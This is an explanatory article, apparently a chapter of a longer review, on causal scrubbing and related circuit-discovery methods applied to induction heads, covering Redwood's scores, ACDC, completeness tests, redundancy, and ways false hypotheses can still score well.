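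The use of absolute values may be part of the reason. If one replacement raises the loss on a token and another lowers it, their combined absolute change is smaller than the sum of their separate absolute changes. If the three unexplained shares combined like independent random errors, as the square root of the sum of their squares, the joint scores would be 22% and 46%, which is closer to the actual figures but still too low. The replacements probably also damage many of the same predictions. The multiplication in 2022 may have depended on the measure or the selected tokens, and was not a general property of how these heads work.

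### Enough paths or all the paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain that their test measures whether the listed paths are sufficient to produce the model's behaviour. A sufficient list can leave out paths that the model uses, so a score of 73.5% doesn't imply that the researchers have found about three quarters of the mechanism.

Their example is a model with nine identical components that each vote yes or no, and the majority decides the output. Suppose you list five as important and replace the votes of the other four with votes from another text. The five always agree, so the output never changes and the unexplained effect is zero. The hypothesis scores 100%, although it leaves out four components that do the same work as the five listed. A list of all nine would also score 100%, but researchers usually prefer the shorter explanation when two score equally well.

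Real components are rarely identical, but something similar happens when several related heuristics feed into a function that levels off. Suppose each of nine heuristics adds 2 to or subtracts 2 from a total, and a sigmoid turns the total into a probability. If all nine add, the total is 18. If the hypothesis includes only seven of them and the other two now subtract, the total is 10 and the probability is still above 0.9999, so adding the last two to the hypothesis would barely improve its score.

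Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out the heads that copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore distinguished between faithfulness (whether a circuit performs like the whole model) and completeness (whether it contains everything the model uses). To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether both got worse by the same amount.

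Their circuit of 26 heads achieved 87% of the model's performance, and it looked complete when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But with a targeted search, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, which the high faithfulness score had not revealed. The largest gap was almost as big as the model's original performance on the task.

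Testing every possible set of heads takes too long, so many researchers instead remove the circuit and see what the rest of the model can still do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis (2026)* defines completeness this way, with an ideal score of zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. The model predicts "eat" as the next word in a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the probability of "eat". With those neurons switched off, the model still gave "eat" 20% of its original probability.

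The result of this check depends on how you remove the components. In the voting example, if the five listed components abstain, the other four still produce the right answer, so you can see that the list was incomplete. If the five instead cast votes from another text, they outvote the four, and the list looks complete. But abstention weakens the ordinary sufficiency test, because a single component can then decide the vote alone and score 100%.

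*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty in terms of logic gates. Replacing activations in a normal run, as path patching does, can identify all the inputs that a component needs jointly (an AND gate) and all those whose effects add up. It can't reliably identify all the inputs when any one of them would be enough (an OR gate). Restoring the normal activations in a run on the wrong text finds these alternatives but can miss inputs that only work together. The paper recommends combining the two methods.

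Such alternatives are likely in the induction heads, because several first-layer heads carry copies of the same token. A path can therefore be missing from the 73.5% hypothesis because it does nothing or because another path already supplies the same information. You could distinguish these cases by replacing only the listed paths into heads 1.5 and 1.6 and measuring how much the heads still help. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

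## Tests of the same story in other models

Redwood's refined hypotheses specify which tokens reach the induction heads, but not how a head with so few dimensions can recognise and copy any of roughly 50,000 tokens. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, studied this problem in a two-layer attention-only model that Neel Nanda made available.

### Two tokens in 256 dimensions

Roger describes a model whose residual stream has 256 dimensions at each position and whose attention heads each pass on only 32. In the Dursley text, the position of the first "ley" has to hold both "ley" and the information that "urs" came before it after the first layer. The embedding of a single token can use all 256 dimensions, so storing both requires compression. The induction head then has to carry "ley" to the second "urs" as 32 numbers.

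The unembedding identifies a token by taking a dot product with that token's direction, so it confuses tokens with similar directions. This makes 32 dimensions crowded for 50,000 tokens, even though 32 numbers are in principle more than enough to label them (16 binary digits would do). If all 50,000 directions were random, the closest competitor to any given token would have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 in 256 dimensions and about 0.65 in 32. Real embeddings aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide to the crowding.

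Roger proposed two ways in which a model might cope with an AB...A sequence.

- **Separate storage.** B occupies only part of the 256 dimensions, and the previous-token head writes a compressed A into the rest. The induction head copies a rough version of B. Compressing A does little harm, because a match only has to be approximate, but B must survive well enough for the model to name the exact token.
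- **Subtraction.** The previous-token head writes A with its sign flipped, so the position of B holds B − A, which serves as both key and value. The induction head copies this to the last position, where the residual stream already contains A, and (B − A) + A = B. For this to work, A has to survive two rounds of copying almost intact, or it won't cancel.

To test these ideas, Roger built sequences of random tokens that contained AB and ended in a second A, with ten random tokens in each gap. For comparison, he shuffled everything except the last token, so that B almost never came right after A. Induction strength is the difference in the log odds of B between the two versions:

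$$S = \ln\frac{P(B \mid \text{induction})}{1-P(B \mid \text{induction})} - \ln\frac{P(B \mid \text{shuffled})}{1-P(B \mid \text{shuffled})}$$

For example, if the original order raises the probability of B from 1% to 50%, the strength is 4.6. B appears in both versions, so a general tendency to repeat earlier tokens should mostly cancel out.

Roger measured induction on the first 10,000 tokens of the vocabulary, using each in 256 sequences as A and in 256 as B. Induction worked fairly well for almost all of them, so the model doesn't save space by supporting only a small set of tokens. But its strength varied widely between tokens. The textbook rule doesn't account for this variation, because it is the same whatever A and B are.

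Induction strength varied by similar amounts across tokens in the role of A and tokens in the role of B, which is also evidence against separate storage. If B is the token that must be preserved through compression, the strength should vary more across tokens in the role of B. Subtraction fits the similar variation better because it requires an accurate copy of both tokens.

Another result fits neither hypothesis well. Roger measured how much the AB pattern raised the odds of tokens whose unembedding directions are close to B's. Relative to random tokens, their odds rose roughly half as much as B's, as you might expect from a blurred copy. But the gain dropped sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, then hardly changed out to the 15th nearest. Roger suspected that the presence of B itself in the text matters in some way that neither hypothesis predicts.

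The spillover may have a simpler cause. If the head writes a vector $w$, the logit of any token $t$ changes by $u_t \cdot w$, where $u_t$ is that token's unembedding direction. Even a perfect copy, with $w$ pointing along $u_B$, would therefore raise similar tokens in proportion to their similarity. If the nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.5 with B and the 15th has 0.4, the effect drops steeply after B and then nearly levels off, without any extra mechanism. The spillover is therefore weak evidence about compression, and the variation between tokens is more informative.

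Roger looked only at the model's inputs and outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weak token fails at the matching step or at the copying step. It does show that a hypothesis can list all the right paths and still not predict which tokens the mechanism handles badly, a gap that scrubbing by paths can't fill.

It is also unclear how much this model differs from Redwood's. The name of Nanda's *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code* implies a width of 512, twice the width Roger reports. Nanda also hosts a copy of Redwood's model as *redwood-attn-only-2l*, which Roger may have used instead.

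### Letting an algorithm look for the circuit

Redwood's researchers found heads 1.5 and 1.6 by looking at attention patterns and then guessed which paths mattered. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search for paths in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), using an algorithm called ACDC. One of their test cases was induction in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. This is almost certainly the model from the scrubbing experiments, since its identifier in their code begins with "redwood_attn".

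ACDC treats the model as a graph and tries to delete as many edges as possible. The graph has 305 edges, which is the number you get by counting

- 192 from the first-layer heads to the queries, keys and values of the second layer,
- 48 from the embedding to the queries, keys and values of all sixteen heads,
- 48 that connect each query, key and value to its own head,
- 17 from the heads and the embedding to the output.

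Drawn in this graph, the textbook circuit for both induction heads takes about 20 edges.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one by one, replaces what the edge carries with its value on another text, and checks how much the model's predictions change. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the circuit so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

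$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they agree on every token. It is a stricter comparison than loss recovered, because predicting better than the model does not improve a circuit's score. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

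Conmy's team used 40 OpenWebText passages of 300 tokens and scored only the predictions of the second B in AB...AB. Induction gives the right answer at these positions, so a circuit has to account for less of the model's behavior than with Redwood's broader selection.

At a threshold of 0.5623, ACDC returned a circuit that included the three expected heads, 0.0 in the first layer and 1.5 and 1.6 in the second. It found all three whether it replaced activations with those from another text or with zeros. An algorithm that can delete edges in many combinations might find a circuit in any model, so Conmy and colleagues also ran their searches on a copy of the model with scrambled weights. The circuits they found there matched the original model's predictions much less well.

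The ACDC result confirms which heads matter most, but it is a less specific test of what they do than Redwood's. Conmy and colleagues explain that each circuit ACDC considers is a simple causal scrubbing hypothesis in which an edge either matters or doesn't. If ACDC keeps an edge, it keeps all the information the edge carries. For instance, the edge from head 0.0 to the keys of head 1.5 carries everything head 0.0 writes, whereas Redwood kept only what the head copies from the previous position.

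The search can also miss edges. It gave better circuits for induction when it went through the heads in increasing numerical order, but the order shouldn't matter if each edge either is or isn't important. Redundancy may be one reason it does. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output, and ACDC deleted the first one it tried and kept the other. In the same way, ACDC could easily delete some of the duplicate routes that Redwood's first refinement restored.

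*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a search over structures within the weight matrices rather than over whole heads. The models were deeper attention-only transformers with one head per layer, trained on a two-hop version of induction. The circuits used the directions that the task strictly requires, plus a few "aiding" directions that slightly raised accuracy by drawing attention away from irrelevant tokens. A head-level search can't detect the aiding directions because they run between heads that are already in the circuit.

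### Three statistical tests of ACDC's circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether the induction circuit that ACDC had found with zero ablation has the properties people expect of a circuit. They applied the same tests to three other circuits found in trained transformers and to two that a compiler had built into a transformer.

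| Test | What should be true of an ideal circuit | Result for the induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Circuit and full model outperform each other equally often | Fails: the circuit does better on 3% of inputs |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Passes (p = 0.669) |
| Minimality | Removing any edge matters more than removing a randomly added one | Passes |

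The induction circuit was the only one of the four circuits from trained models to pass two of the three tests, so Shi and colleagues rated it the closest to the ideal.

A circuit passes the equivalence test if it beats the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The induction circuit beat it on only 3%, the worst result of the four. But the test counts how often the circuit wins and ignores the margin. On Redwood's 2022 scale, a circuit whose loss was 0.005 higher than the model's on every prediction would recover about 91% and never beat the model. So the 3% shows that the edges outside the circuit almost always help, but not by how much.

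The independence test is closer to the experiment that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not report. Shi and colleagues removed the circuit, scored the rest of the model on each input, and found no detectable relation between those scores and the full model's. Together with the equivalence result, this suggests that the other edges improve the circuit's predictions but can't perform induction without it. Redwood's refinements also suggest this, since most of the added routes supply better versions of tokens that the basic circuit already uses.

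A circuit passes the independence test when the researchers fail to find a relation, but Shi and colleagues did not study how often their test misses a real one. They used the same 40 passages as ACDC. They removed the circuit by zero ablation, which might have made the rest of the model score badly even if it contained a working alternative.

The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges, not missing ones. For each edge in the circuit, Shi and colleagues compared the effect of removing it with the effects of removing 1,000 edges from random paths they had added. Removing each circuit edge had a clearly larger effect. Some well-known circuits did worse. In GPT-2 small, for example, they could remove about half the edges from a circuit for comparing years without making it any less faithful to the model.

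The induction circuit matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, so it is far from an arbitrary selection. However, random circuits are an easy standard to beat compared with a slightly larger induction circuit.

### Partial matches in trained two-layer models

A circuit diagram doesn't show whether an induction head needs an exact match. Redwood had suspected "soft" induction, which also uses partial matches, in its own model. Earlier theory had mostly treated attention as a hard choice, in which the head attends only to exact matches and predicts each next token in proportion to how often it followed them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the same two-layer circuit can also weigh partial matches, giving past contexts more attention the more they resemble the current one.

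Models trained on artificial sequences did combine evidence from longer and shorter matches, as older statistical language models do when the exact phrase is rare. This suggests a plausible purpose for Redwood's three-token window, which is to let the model use a longer, more reliable match when there is one and a shorter match otherwise.

The start marker turned out to have a use as well. Suppose there are $n$ equally good matches, each with attention score $m$, and the start marker has score $s$. Ignoring all other tokens, softmax gives the matches a combined weight of

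$$\frac{n e^{m}}{n e^{m} + e^{s}} = \frac{n}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = e^{s-m}$$

With $\kappa = 2$, a single match gets a third of the attention, while ten matches together get five sixths. The head therefore predicts that a pattern will repeat weakly after one occurrence and strongly after many. Statisticians get the same effect by adding a few imaginary observations to the counts, and in the right setting the models' predictions matched those of the best possible predictor of this kind. Attention to the start marker determines the strength of the head's prediction here, although it is usually described as a way for a head to do nothing.

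These results all concern the two-layer mechanism directly, so they are more relevant to Redwood's hypotheses than most work on large models. But the sequences came from simple random processes in which the best strategy is known, so the results don't show how much of the missing loss on web text is due to partial matching.

### Induction heads in large models

Large models have feed-forward layers and dozens of attention layers, and researchers usually identify their induction heads by behaviour rather than mechanism. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Redwood's scrubs on another model, but recent studies can show whether the elements that the textbook hypothesis leaves out also appear in other models.

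Some induction heads also use tokens further back than the current one. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They scrambled a line from Shakespeare's *Richard III* in three ways and showed the model each version three times in mixed order. All three versions contain the same words, so a head that matches only the current token should attend equally to the tokens that followed it in each version. Most of the heads attended more to the version that the current passage came from. One of them spread its attention evenly at first and became selective only after the third repetition.

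The heads must therefore receive information about what preceded the token, as the heads in Redwood's model do with their three-token window. But Saanum and Schulz measured only attention patterns and didn't intervene in the model. In a network this deep, the information could have come through many layers, so the finding supports this part of the hypothesis but doesn't show how the information reaches the heads.

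Induction heads can also match tokens that are similar rather than identical. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for inspecting attention heads, describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to rhyme. In one poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent something recognisable. The largest contribution came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

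This has the same structure as the textbook account, except that a sound has to match instead of a token. It also agrees with Redwood's finding that the initial account was nearly right about values but not about queries. Other heads in the same model matched words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists. Luger and colleagues found literal copying mostly in early layers and fuzzier matching in middle layers.

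Such attributions explain individual examples but don't test the whole head. For another head in the same study, the attributions correctly showed that it links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, but they didn't show that it attends strongly only for years up to 1986. The researchers found that limit by trying one year after another.

The redundancy that complicates circuit searches in small models is much greater in large ones. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) gave six models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy (the repetition gain). Wang then froze the outputs of the five heads in each model with the strongest induction pattern at their average value. A separate run did the same to a larger community of heads, selected because their weights connect them closely. The table gives the share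 of the repetition gain that disappeared.

| Model | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, as many as in the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

The highest figure for five heads, GPT-Neo's 63.7%, is the least trustworthy, because the model loses about as much when you freeze 32 random heads. Wang treats GPT-Neo as a caveat rather than evidence. The figures for the other five models range from 3.6% to 60.8%.

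The 3.6% figure may understate how much the five heads in GPT-2 large normally do, because other heads could have taken over once Wang froze them, like the backup module in Redwood's example. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes another kind of backup. Without its 32 strongest token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase passages it would otherwise have copied word for word.

Removing heads is also easy to get wrong. If you set part of an attention layer's output to zero after the output matrix has combined the heads, you delete a mixture of all the heads. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.057) between the effects measured this way and those measured correctly. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Even with the correct method, the evidence that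 the top five mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak.

Wang's most direct evidence on the textbook mechanism concerns a previous-token head in GPT-2 small. Judging by the weights, this head has the strongest connection of any earlier head to the keys of all five induction heads, which fits the textbook account. But freezing it alone removed only 1.9% of the repetition gain, so the K-composition link exists but the model barely depends on this head for it. In Redwood's model, the claim that keys come only from the previous-token head recovered 79%. In GPT-2 small, a hypothesis that names a single previous-token head would probably leave out several others that can play the same role.

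## When a wrong explanation passes the test

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a trained model like Redwood's, so you can't check whether causal scrubbing has accepted a false explanation of it. In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and their co-authors made this check possible by writing small programs whose workings they knew exactly. They used Redwood's code to score true and false hypotheses about these programs.

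### Twenty-four ways to add four digits

One program adds four random digits from left to right, as $((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$. It always gets the sum right, so its squared error is 0, compared with 68.2 when the labels are shuffled. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which a program could add the digits, and scrubbed each one.

The method did well. Swapping $x_0$ and $x_1$ left the error at about 0, as it should, because the order within the first addition doesn't matter. Other changes of order raised the error, and more so when the hypothesis got more steps wrong. For example, if a hypothesis swaps $x_2$ and $x_3$, scrubbing holds the fourth digit fixed where the program reads the third. The third digit can then vary, so an unrelated number enters the sum.

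This program always answered correctly, though, so replacements could only make its answers worse. A model that makes errors is harder to test, because a replacement can also correct a mistake.

### Errors that cancel out

The next task is XOR, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The model gets this wrong half the time because it returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, so the model is equally likely to answer 0 or 1.

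| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing, although the error on each input has changed. Scheurer's team counted this as 100% recovered. Strictly speaking, the percentage is undefined, because random labels also give an average error of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero.

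Their second example avoids this problem. The model adds up a list of numbers that always ends in 1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2. For [4, 9, 6, 1] it answers 22 instead of 20. Its average absolute error is 2, compared with 6 for random labels. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random.

| Last number | Replacement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
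| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2, and the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%.

The cancellation is exact only because the score is the absolute error. With squared error, the loss would rise from 4 to 6. With Redwood's log loss, random changes also tend to raise the average loss. For example, a prediction with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If scrubbing raises the log odds by 2 half the time and lowers them by 2 the other half, the average loss rises to 1.13. Random damage therefore doesn't cancel out unless the original model is wrong in a systematic way that scrubbing happens to correct.

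Induction heads do make such mistakes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found one after the second "Newport", where the patched model did better because it was worse at induction. Redwood's 2022 dataset could contain similar cases, so cancellation could have inflated the 86%. The 2023 measure, which doesn't let improvements offset damage, gave 76% for a similar hypothesis on the same list of tokens. The two hypotheses differ in several ways, so the ten-point difference is only a rough indication of how large the effect might be. Cancellation would not explain why the textbook hypothesis did so badly, since improvements on some tokens would have raised its score too.

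### Leaving out the parts that do harm

Redwood Research had already described other ways for a false or incomplete hypothesis to pass. One involves circuits that suppress a heuristic when it might not apply. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads lower the score of the correct name. On inputs where the heuristic works, these circuits only hurt the model's performance, so leaving them out makes the heuristic look stronger than it is.

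Suppose an induction head adds 4 to the logit of the right token, an inhibitory component subtracts 1, and a third component adds 1, for a total of 4. If your explanation lists only the induction head, and the replacements for the other two components have no effect on average, the total is still 4. You would conclude that the explanation is complete even though it omits two components.

Something similar could happen within an induction head's attention score. A term that discourages copying hurts predictions wherever copying would be right, so replacing it there could make up for the loss of a useful term elsewhere. This may have inflated the 86% a little, because Redwood selected tokens after which induction helps on average. But the dataset also includes places where copying gives the wrong answer, where replacing the term hurts predictions and counts against the hypothesis.

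Another problem is noise. If two error terms each have variance $v$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of their sum is

$$\text{Var}(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2) = 2v(1+\rho)$$

When scrubbing draws the two terms from different inputs, their errors become uncorrelated, and the variance of the summed error becomes $2v$, where $v$ is the variance of each error. If the errors were perfectly correlated before scrubbing, this halves the variance from $4v$, and the scrubbed model can perform better than it should. If the errors tended to cancel, scrubbing increases the variance.

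The parenthesis model provides a likely example. In one experiment, Redwood sampled some of the model's activations separately at each position instead of all together. This permits more replacements, so you would expect recovery to fall, but it rose from 77% to 81%.

Redwood's induction tests leave less room for this. All the replacement activations for a text came from a single partner text, so they kept their usual correlations with each other. Scrubbing broke only their correlations with the activations it did not replace. Losing those correlations could have raised or lowered either score, and there is no particular reason to think it inflated the 86%.

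The appendix by Redwood Research describes a stranger failure. A model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. In EASY mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In HARD mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The best strategy, which earns 0.25 points on average, is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode.

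Under the false hypothesis that the model gives the correct answer in HARD mode, a HARD input whose answer is 1 can be swapped with any EASY input on which the model guesses 1. Half of the replacements for HARD inputs are EASY inputs like these, and each produces the right answer and earns 10 points. The average on HARD inputs rises from 0 to 5, while the average on EASY inputs falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed model earns about 2.6 points, ten times as much as the original.

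The wrong explanation passes because the correct answer helps determine the replacements. In the induction tests, each text's partner was chosen independently of which token came next, which rules out this failure for both the 35% and the 86% results.

### Features that agree on the data

If two features always agree on a dataset, causal scrubbing can't show which one the model computes. An explanation based on the wrong feature still gets a good score if the two nearly always agree.

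Redwood had this problem with the parenthesis model. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and no parenthesis closes before one has opened. Redwood first tested the idea that two heads compare the counts and a third checks the nesting. That explanation recovered 88%. The two heads turned out to also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and adding this raised the score to 93%. The two versions differ only on strings that have equal counts but start with a closing parenthesis. Redwood noted that the 88% alone would not have made clear that the feature needed correcting.

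This problem matters much less for the induction heads, because most of Redwood's claims about them concern paths. Causal scrubbing runs any path the hypothesis leaves out on unrelated text, whatever correlations exist in the original. Only the fifth refinement sorts positions by a feature, so a misidentified feature could have raised the 89% result, but not the 86% or 35% results.

The test also checks only what a node computes, not how. Scheurer's team wrote a program that decides whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ and described it with a single node that computes $x_0 > x_1$. The two always agree on digits from 1 to 9, so the scrubbed loss was 0. They disagree when $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = -3$, because 2 is greater than −3 but 1/2 is not less than −1/3. An explanation that passes on one dataset can therefore fail on another, and you can't tell this from its score on the first.

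A hypothesis with a node labelled "sorts the list" fits a model that uses either quicksort or mergesort. Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, replied that this holds only as long as the hypothesis treats sorting as a single node. If you split the node into the steps of quicksort and the model uses mergesort, the test should fail. Redwood's refined hypotheses are similarly vague about what the induction heads do with the tokens they receive. This made the 86% score easier to reach than if the hypotheses had also specified how the heads compare those tokens.

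### Beaten by a constant guess

The most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis model recovered 72%, although its loss was higher than a constant guess based on the share of balanced strings would give. That guess would have recovered 87% on Redwood's scale. The figures in the table are Redwood's, except those for the guess, which are calculated.

| | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
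| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Three heads, plus how two of them get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Three heads, plus how the third gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Three heads, plus both additions | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The constant guess has a lower loss than the scrubbed model under two of the three hypotheses, although the scrubbed model is more accurate under all three. Redwood's researchers later regretted leaving this comparison out of the write-up. They still considered the explanation meaningful, and expected the scrubbed model to do much better than a constant guess if its confidence were adjusted to match its accuracy.

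The baseline for the induction heads is much stricter than shuffled labels but has a milder form of the same weakness. It replaces the two heads' outputs with their outputs on another text, which can promote the wrong token. Heads that found no match and added nothing might raise the loss less. Suppose the loss in that case were 0.205, a made-up figure, instead of the baseline's 0.213. A hypothesis under which the heads never performed induction would then recover 15%. Measured from 0.205, the textbook hypothesis would recover only 23% and the fourth refinement 84%. If this effect exists, it inflated both scores, and the lower one by more.

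### Stricter scores and an adversary

Scheurer's team recommended looking at the loss on individual examples, which exposes the wrong explanation in both of their cases. Redwood's researchers told the team that they had also started doing this.

A reader of the post wanted to compare the outputs of the scrubbed and original models directly, for instance by KL divergence, as ACDC does. Two models can have the same average loss and still give very different answers. KL divergence is never negative, so differences on one input can't cancel those on another.

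Shlegeris resisted this because the average is sometimes what you want to explain. You might want to know why a model does well on a test set to predict whether it will do well elsewhere, and random noise in its outputs doesn't help you predict that.

Comparing outputs doesn't catch everything either. In a discussion of the appendix, a Redwood researcher gave the example of a model that computes

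$$f(x) = \sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$$

An explanation that finds only one of the three components matches the output on every input, and still misses two thirds of the model.

Redwood proposed using an adversary, an idea it credits largely to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory. The adversary adds details to the hypothesis that forbid some of the replacements, and looks for the additions that change the score most. This can reveal something important that the hypothesis left out.

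In the XOR example, the false hypothesis allows swaps between 00 and 10, where the model is right, and between 01 and 11, where it is wrong. Random swaps spoil half of the right answers and correct half of the wrong ones, so the average error stays at 0.5. An adversary can add to the hypothesis that the first bit matters whenever the second is 1. This rules out swaps between 01 and 11, so the wrong answers stay wrong and the average error rises to 0.75. If the adversary can also choose each replacement, it will always swap 00 with 10, and the error reaches 1.

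The adversarial approach had serious gaps when Redwood published it. The adversary may want to divide the model into parts that don't fit the original hypothesis, and nobody knew how to combine the two divisions. Redwood also suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. Scheurer's team added that a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

The published scores for the induction heads come from random replacements. An adversary who chose the most damaging permitted replacements could only lower these scores. The 86% score might fall a little or a lot, but the textbook hypothesis would not score above 35%.

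### Many circuits for one behaviour

The choice of replacement values can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other questions hardly changed the preference. Their activations were nearly the same for every capital, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needs, but no detectable information about the particular question.

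Resampling avoids this mistake, so the mistake can't have distorted Redwood's scores. Saturation, which *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* warns about, isn't a problem for these scores either. On a copying task, GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time, so removing a head could make it much less confident without changing any of its answers. Redwood used log loss, which changes with the model's confidence even when its answers stay the same.

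Several different circuits may pass the same test, which is a harder problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then checked every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of these networks had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope that the problem is less severe in language models.

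Pretrained models show the same ambiguity. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the sentence about Mary and John, with a penalty for reusing connections from circuits already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, about 4% of all the distinct connections in the two circuits combined.

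It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. With the first removed, the rest of the model still contained 93% of the second but chose the right name only 46% of the time. Either the few shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, and it zeroed everything outside them. A circuit found this way may do the task in isolation without being one that the full network uses.

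Yavuz's evidence comes from smaller changes to an otherwise intact model. In a second study, three language models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar". Changing a group of 12 neurons could make a model prefer the intermediate step, "Simba". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where changing the whole group changed the preferred answer, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it too.

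Researchers disagree about what such results mean. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) concludes that structurally different circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters carry out the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that different reasonable choices of method produce different circuits, but those circuits were not interchangeable.

A hypothesis about the induction heads that uses different paths might score as well as Redwood's, so the 86% can't show that Redwood found the only good explanation. Finding another one wouldn't mean the 86% was too high as a measure of loss.

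Because of redundancy, however, the textbook circuit might work better on its own than 35% suggests, even though the intact model doesn't use it alone. Resampling makes the other first-layer heads supply copies of an unrelated token, and the plain embedding might be enough if those heads output nothing instead.

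## What an incomplete score says about the explanation

Even if false passes barely inflated Redwood's scores, it isn't obvious how to interpret an explanation that recovers 35% or 86% of the loss. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris has drawn different conclusions from the scores at different times. Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's 2021 paper, thinks the scores refine the textbook account more than they undermine it.

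### How Shlegeris's reading changed

When the first causal scrubbing experiments gave low scores, Shlegeris considered the explanations "seriously, problematically incomplete". A few months later, Shlegeris was much more agnostic, writing in a comment on Redwood Research's main post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

The comment gives the scores for the induction and parenthesis explanations as "like 20% and 50%", lower than the published 35% and 72%. Shlegeris would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. Explanations with these lower scores were only partly correct, and nobody knew how to measure partial correctness or how much of it was worth having. Shlegeris found it plausible that such explanations were already good enough for making AI systems safe, but also that they were nearly useless for this.

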